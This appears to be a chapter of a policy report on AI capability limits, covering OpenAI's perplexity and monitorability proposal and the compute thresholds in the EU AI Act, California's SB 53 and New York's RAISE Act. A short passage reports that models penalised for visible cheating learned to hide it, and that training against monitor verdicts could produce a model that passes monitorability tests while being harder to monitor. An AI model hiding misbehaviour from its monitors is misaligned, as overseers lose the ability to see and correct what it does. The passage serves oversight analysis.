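Unlike the benchmarks described earlier, perplexity doesn't depend on a pass mark or a hidden unit test, and researchers can compute it on fresh text that no model has seen. But comparisons between companies can be misleading because their models may split text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, with a natural log of −200, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their perplexities are e² and e^1.6, or about 7.4 and 5.0. The second model looks considerably more capable only because it divides the text into smaller pieces. Developers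 could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, though they would still have to agree on which text to use.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, notes that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is more serious because, if perplexity became a binding limit, a developer could stop improving its model's predictions and use the computing power for longer reasoning instead. The model's perplexity would stay within the limit while its abilities grew, which would be Goodhart drift in a measure adopted for safety. The other evaluations would have to detect this, but OpenAI has not specified them.

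OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity changed over time to help establish a shared measure, even though the information is commercially sensitive. According to InfoCom, the values come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on *monitorability*, or how reliably people can follow what a model is doing. This is closer to the true objective than perplexity, but developers could make it unreliable by training against it. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalised for visible signs of cheating can learn to hide them. A developer that used its monitors' verdicts as a training reward might therefore pass the monitorability test with a model that had become harder to monitor.

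#### What the proposal leaves open

The proposal contains no numbers and doesn't specify who would judge whether confidence had risen enough to raise a limit. If the developers decide, they would face the same conflict of interest as Anthropic's and OpenAI's committees do now, except that all of them would benefit from a lenient judgment. InfoCom adds that the text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

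OpenAI also does not explain when a limit should fall. It describes limits that evolve as confidence increases, and Altman writes that they "can increase over time" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in lowered OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards within days, so a limit that moves with confidence should have dropped. But by then companies may already have models above the lower limit, and the proposal does not specify whether they would have to withdraw them.

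OpenAI allows its limits to rise as human capabilities grow, but AI tools already help people do things they could not do alone. If the baseline is a person working with the latest AI, each new model raises human capability and therefore the limit, which permits a stronger model. A baseline of unaided people, or of people with the tools of a particular year, would avoid this circularity. OpenAI used a fixed baseline of this kind for biological weapons in 2025 but has not chosen one for these limits.

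Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and accepts that the details will matter a lot. Institutions that could help work them out are starting to appear. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia is meant to turn general standards into specific criteria that third parties can check. Such checks could address the complaint that OpenAI evaluates itself, if the third parties had access to the models and the power to publish unfavorable results.

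On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. OpenAI's post appeared a few hours later, according to InfoCom. The two companies agree that a developer should have to demonstrate safety before going further. Amodei wants the law to require this. OpenAI wrote that interpreting standards for superintelligence will always need some judgement, but did not say whose.

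## Compute thresholds written into law

By late 2026, the European Union, California and New York had written numerical thresholds into law, while the AI industry was still debating shared capability limits. All three chose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

### Counting the operations

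For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

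That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Austria's regulator arrives at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Training Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the threshold.

Outsiders can check such figures against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Real training runs are slower. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 13 weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

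Lawmakers also have to define which training counts. The EU includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to compute and developers repeat it many times. That share has probably grown as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total passes California's threshold of 10^26, but pretraining alone doesn't.

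### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is linked to risk in three steps. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better, models that predict better tend to have more abilities, and more abilities allow more serious harm. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, acknowledge that none of these links is exact. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in the three steps were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

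They still consider compute the best available first filter. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model. A compute threshold also exempts small developers, since by their 2024 estimate a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

Compute is also harder to game than a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model, which is usually safer.

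### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, places a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

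A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Pinsent Masons notes that the provider can then argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

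The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. This lets the Commission correct the filter's mistakes in both directions, but only if it has the staff to examine individual models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission had 36 people in its evaluation unit when it gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026.

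#### Changing the figure

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by *delegated act*, a measure that changes part of a law without a new legislative procedure. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. An objection from either blocks the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

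By late November 2026, the Commission had not changed the figure, and it doesn't appear to have published a proposal to do so, though it had considered the question for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The EU amended the AI Act that summer but left the threshold unchanged.

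#### Up or down?

The delay may be partly because it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold's purpose as singling out the most advanced models. For this purpose it should rise, since Heim and Koessler report that the largest training runs were growing about fourfold each year. If the purpose is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall, because better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

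A compute threshold can aim to cover the largest training runs or to catch models with certain abilities, and these aims soon require different numbers. Suppose that 10^25 operations was right for both in 2023, that the compute used in the largest runs quadruples every year, and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. By 2026, the threshold should be 6.4 × 10^26 to keep up with the largest runs but 1.25 × 10^24 to keep catching the same abilities, a 512-fold difference.

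The Act directs the Commission to consider both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency", but doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware doesn't make a run of 10^25 operations more dangerous. It only lets more developers afford one, which is a reason to raise the threshold if regulators are overloaded. They would also let it rise if experience shows that models above it are harmless, and they think society may get better at coping with a given level of ability.

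### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden set the first American compute threshold in an executive order in October 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and states have since passed their own laws.

California's SB 53 also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. It puts more duties on "large frontier developers", which have yearly revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology, which cannot change these definitions itself, must advise the legislature every year on whether to update them.

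An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. Amendments described in a California State Assembly committee analysis would have let a new state agency division update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models.

Legislators rewrote the thresholds in New York's RAISE Act before its effective date of 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the law as first signed covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, which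 seems to have removed the provision on distillation. If so, the revision simplified the law but reopened a known gap in using compute as a proxy.

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, when necessary, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
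| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature, which amended the law in 2026 |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce, who had to update it regularly |

### Signs that the proxy is weakening

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing 10^25 FLOP, and a handful that probably had. Epoch AI counted more than 30 worldwide by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26 FLOP. If the EU's evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, there would be more than four models per person, although some will be out of use by then.

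Developers really are using that much compute, so this growth doesn't mean they are gaming the measure. But a threshold meant for the most advanced models now also covers models at the level of 2023's GPT-4, which are far from the frontier.

A newer model can also be better without using more training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Both probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold would have covered them, but ranking them by compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 in capability.

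Distillation is a bigger problem for the filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation can keep capable models below a legal threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by a trillion-parameter model. Training takes 6 × 10^24 operations. Writing the tokens takes another 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The total of 8 × 10^24 is below the EU's threshold unless the larger model's own training also counts.

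Compute that a model uses after release doesn't count toward the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 10^16 operations to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning, so it could do this a billion times before using 10^25 operations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. The paper also notes that older models may stop improving long before they can make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute. Counting compute during use toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model could be above or below it depending on how a customer used the model.

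#### Do developers stay below the threshold on purpose?

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute. The incentive is real, but there appears to be no documented case of a developer cutting a training run short to avoid a legal duty. Developers also already have a reason to save compute, because it is expensive.

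Such behaviour would also be hard to detect. The bunching study of England's four-hour target used data on millions of hospital visits, whereas only a few dozen models are near 10^25, and many developers don't publish their compute. A cluster of models just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24, would be suspicious, but a small one could easily occur by chance.

### A crude filter or a poor guide?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than another number, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also cites Goodhart's law, arguing that vague rules on counting operations leave loopholes. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer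 that such rules could affect, though her arguments don't depend on that.

Part of her evidence is that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, even though training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as training Llama 3 8B.

But Hooker mostly compares models by their number of parameters, which can mislead. She also mentions that a much smaller model beats BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the compute of Llama 3 8B. All of these models used well under 10^25 operations. The comparisons show that methods and data matter a great deal, but not that the most dangerous models will appear below the legal thresholds.

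Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude proxy, but they draw a different conclusion. They think passing a threshold should mainly lead to reporting and closer testing, and that the test results should then decide which safeguards a model needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception to that pattern, but it would still have exceeded the threshold.

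The filter therefore works better for finding the first model with a new dangerous ability than for finding later models that reach it with less compute. If a developer first reaches an ability with 10^27 operations, regulators will learn about it in time to prepare. Once others can reproduce it with 5 × 10^24, their models fall below the threshold, and regulators have to rely on capability tests or on the Commission's power to designate models individually.

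Hooker would replace the fixed figure with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. But a percentile rule covers more large models when developers release more small ones. If the rule covers the top 5% and developers release 200 models in a year, it covers ten. If small developers release another 400, it covers 30, although the large models haven't changed. Heim and Koessler mention another automatic rule, a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That keeps the focus on the frontier, but a single enormous run could exempt every other developer.

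### Easy and hard revision

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, and praises the EU's delegated acts for allowing this. Compute thresholds do go out of date quickly. On the assumptions above, a three-year delay in revising a threshold leaves it 64 times too low for one purpose and eight times too high for the other.

Easy revision also gives companies and governments a reason to keep pressing for change. France and Germany asked for a higher threshold to help their own companies, a goal that has little to do with how dangerous the models are. Frequent changes make planning harder, since a developer may begin a training run under one rule and finish it under another. Companies can also challenge a revised threshold in court, as insurers did with Medicare's cut-offs.

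A threshold that only a legislature can change offers more certainty. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in California can be fairly sure the run will stay below the threshold. But the certainty is incomplete, and legislators also negotiate with companies. New York's amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

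The ease of changing a threshold has mattered less than one might expect. The EU has the easiest procedure still in force, yet it has kept its original figure, while New York's legislature rewrote its law before it took effect. The Commission has the power to change the EU figure, but it also needs a reason to decide. The EU law's phrase "when necessary" sets no deadline, whereas California's department must give its advice every year, even if the legislature ignores it.

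The EU could combine the two approaches by requiring the Commission to decide each year whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold, and to publish its reasons. The Commission would then have to say whether it was trying to follow the frontier or a fixed level of danger. Any increase in duties could apply only to training runs that begin after the decision, so that developers know the rules before they commit the money.
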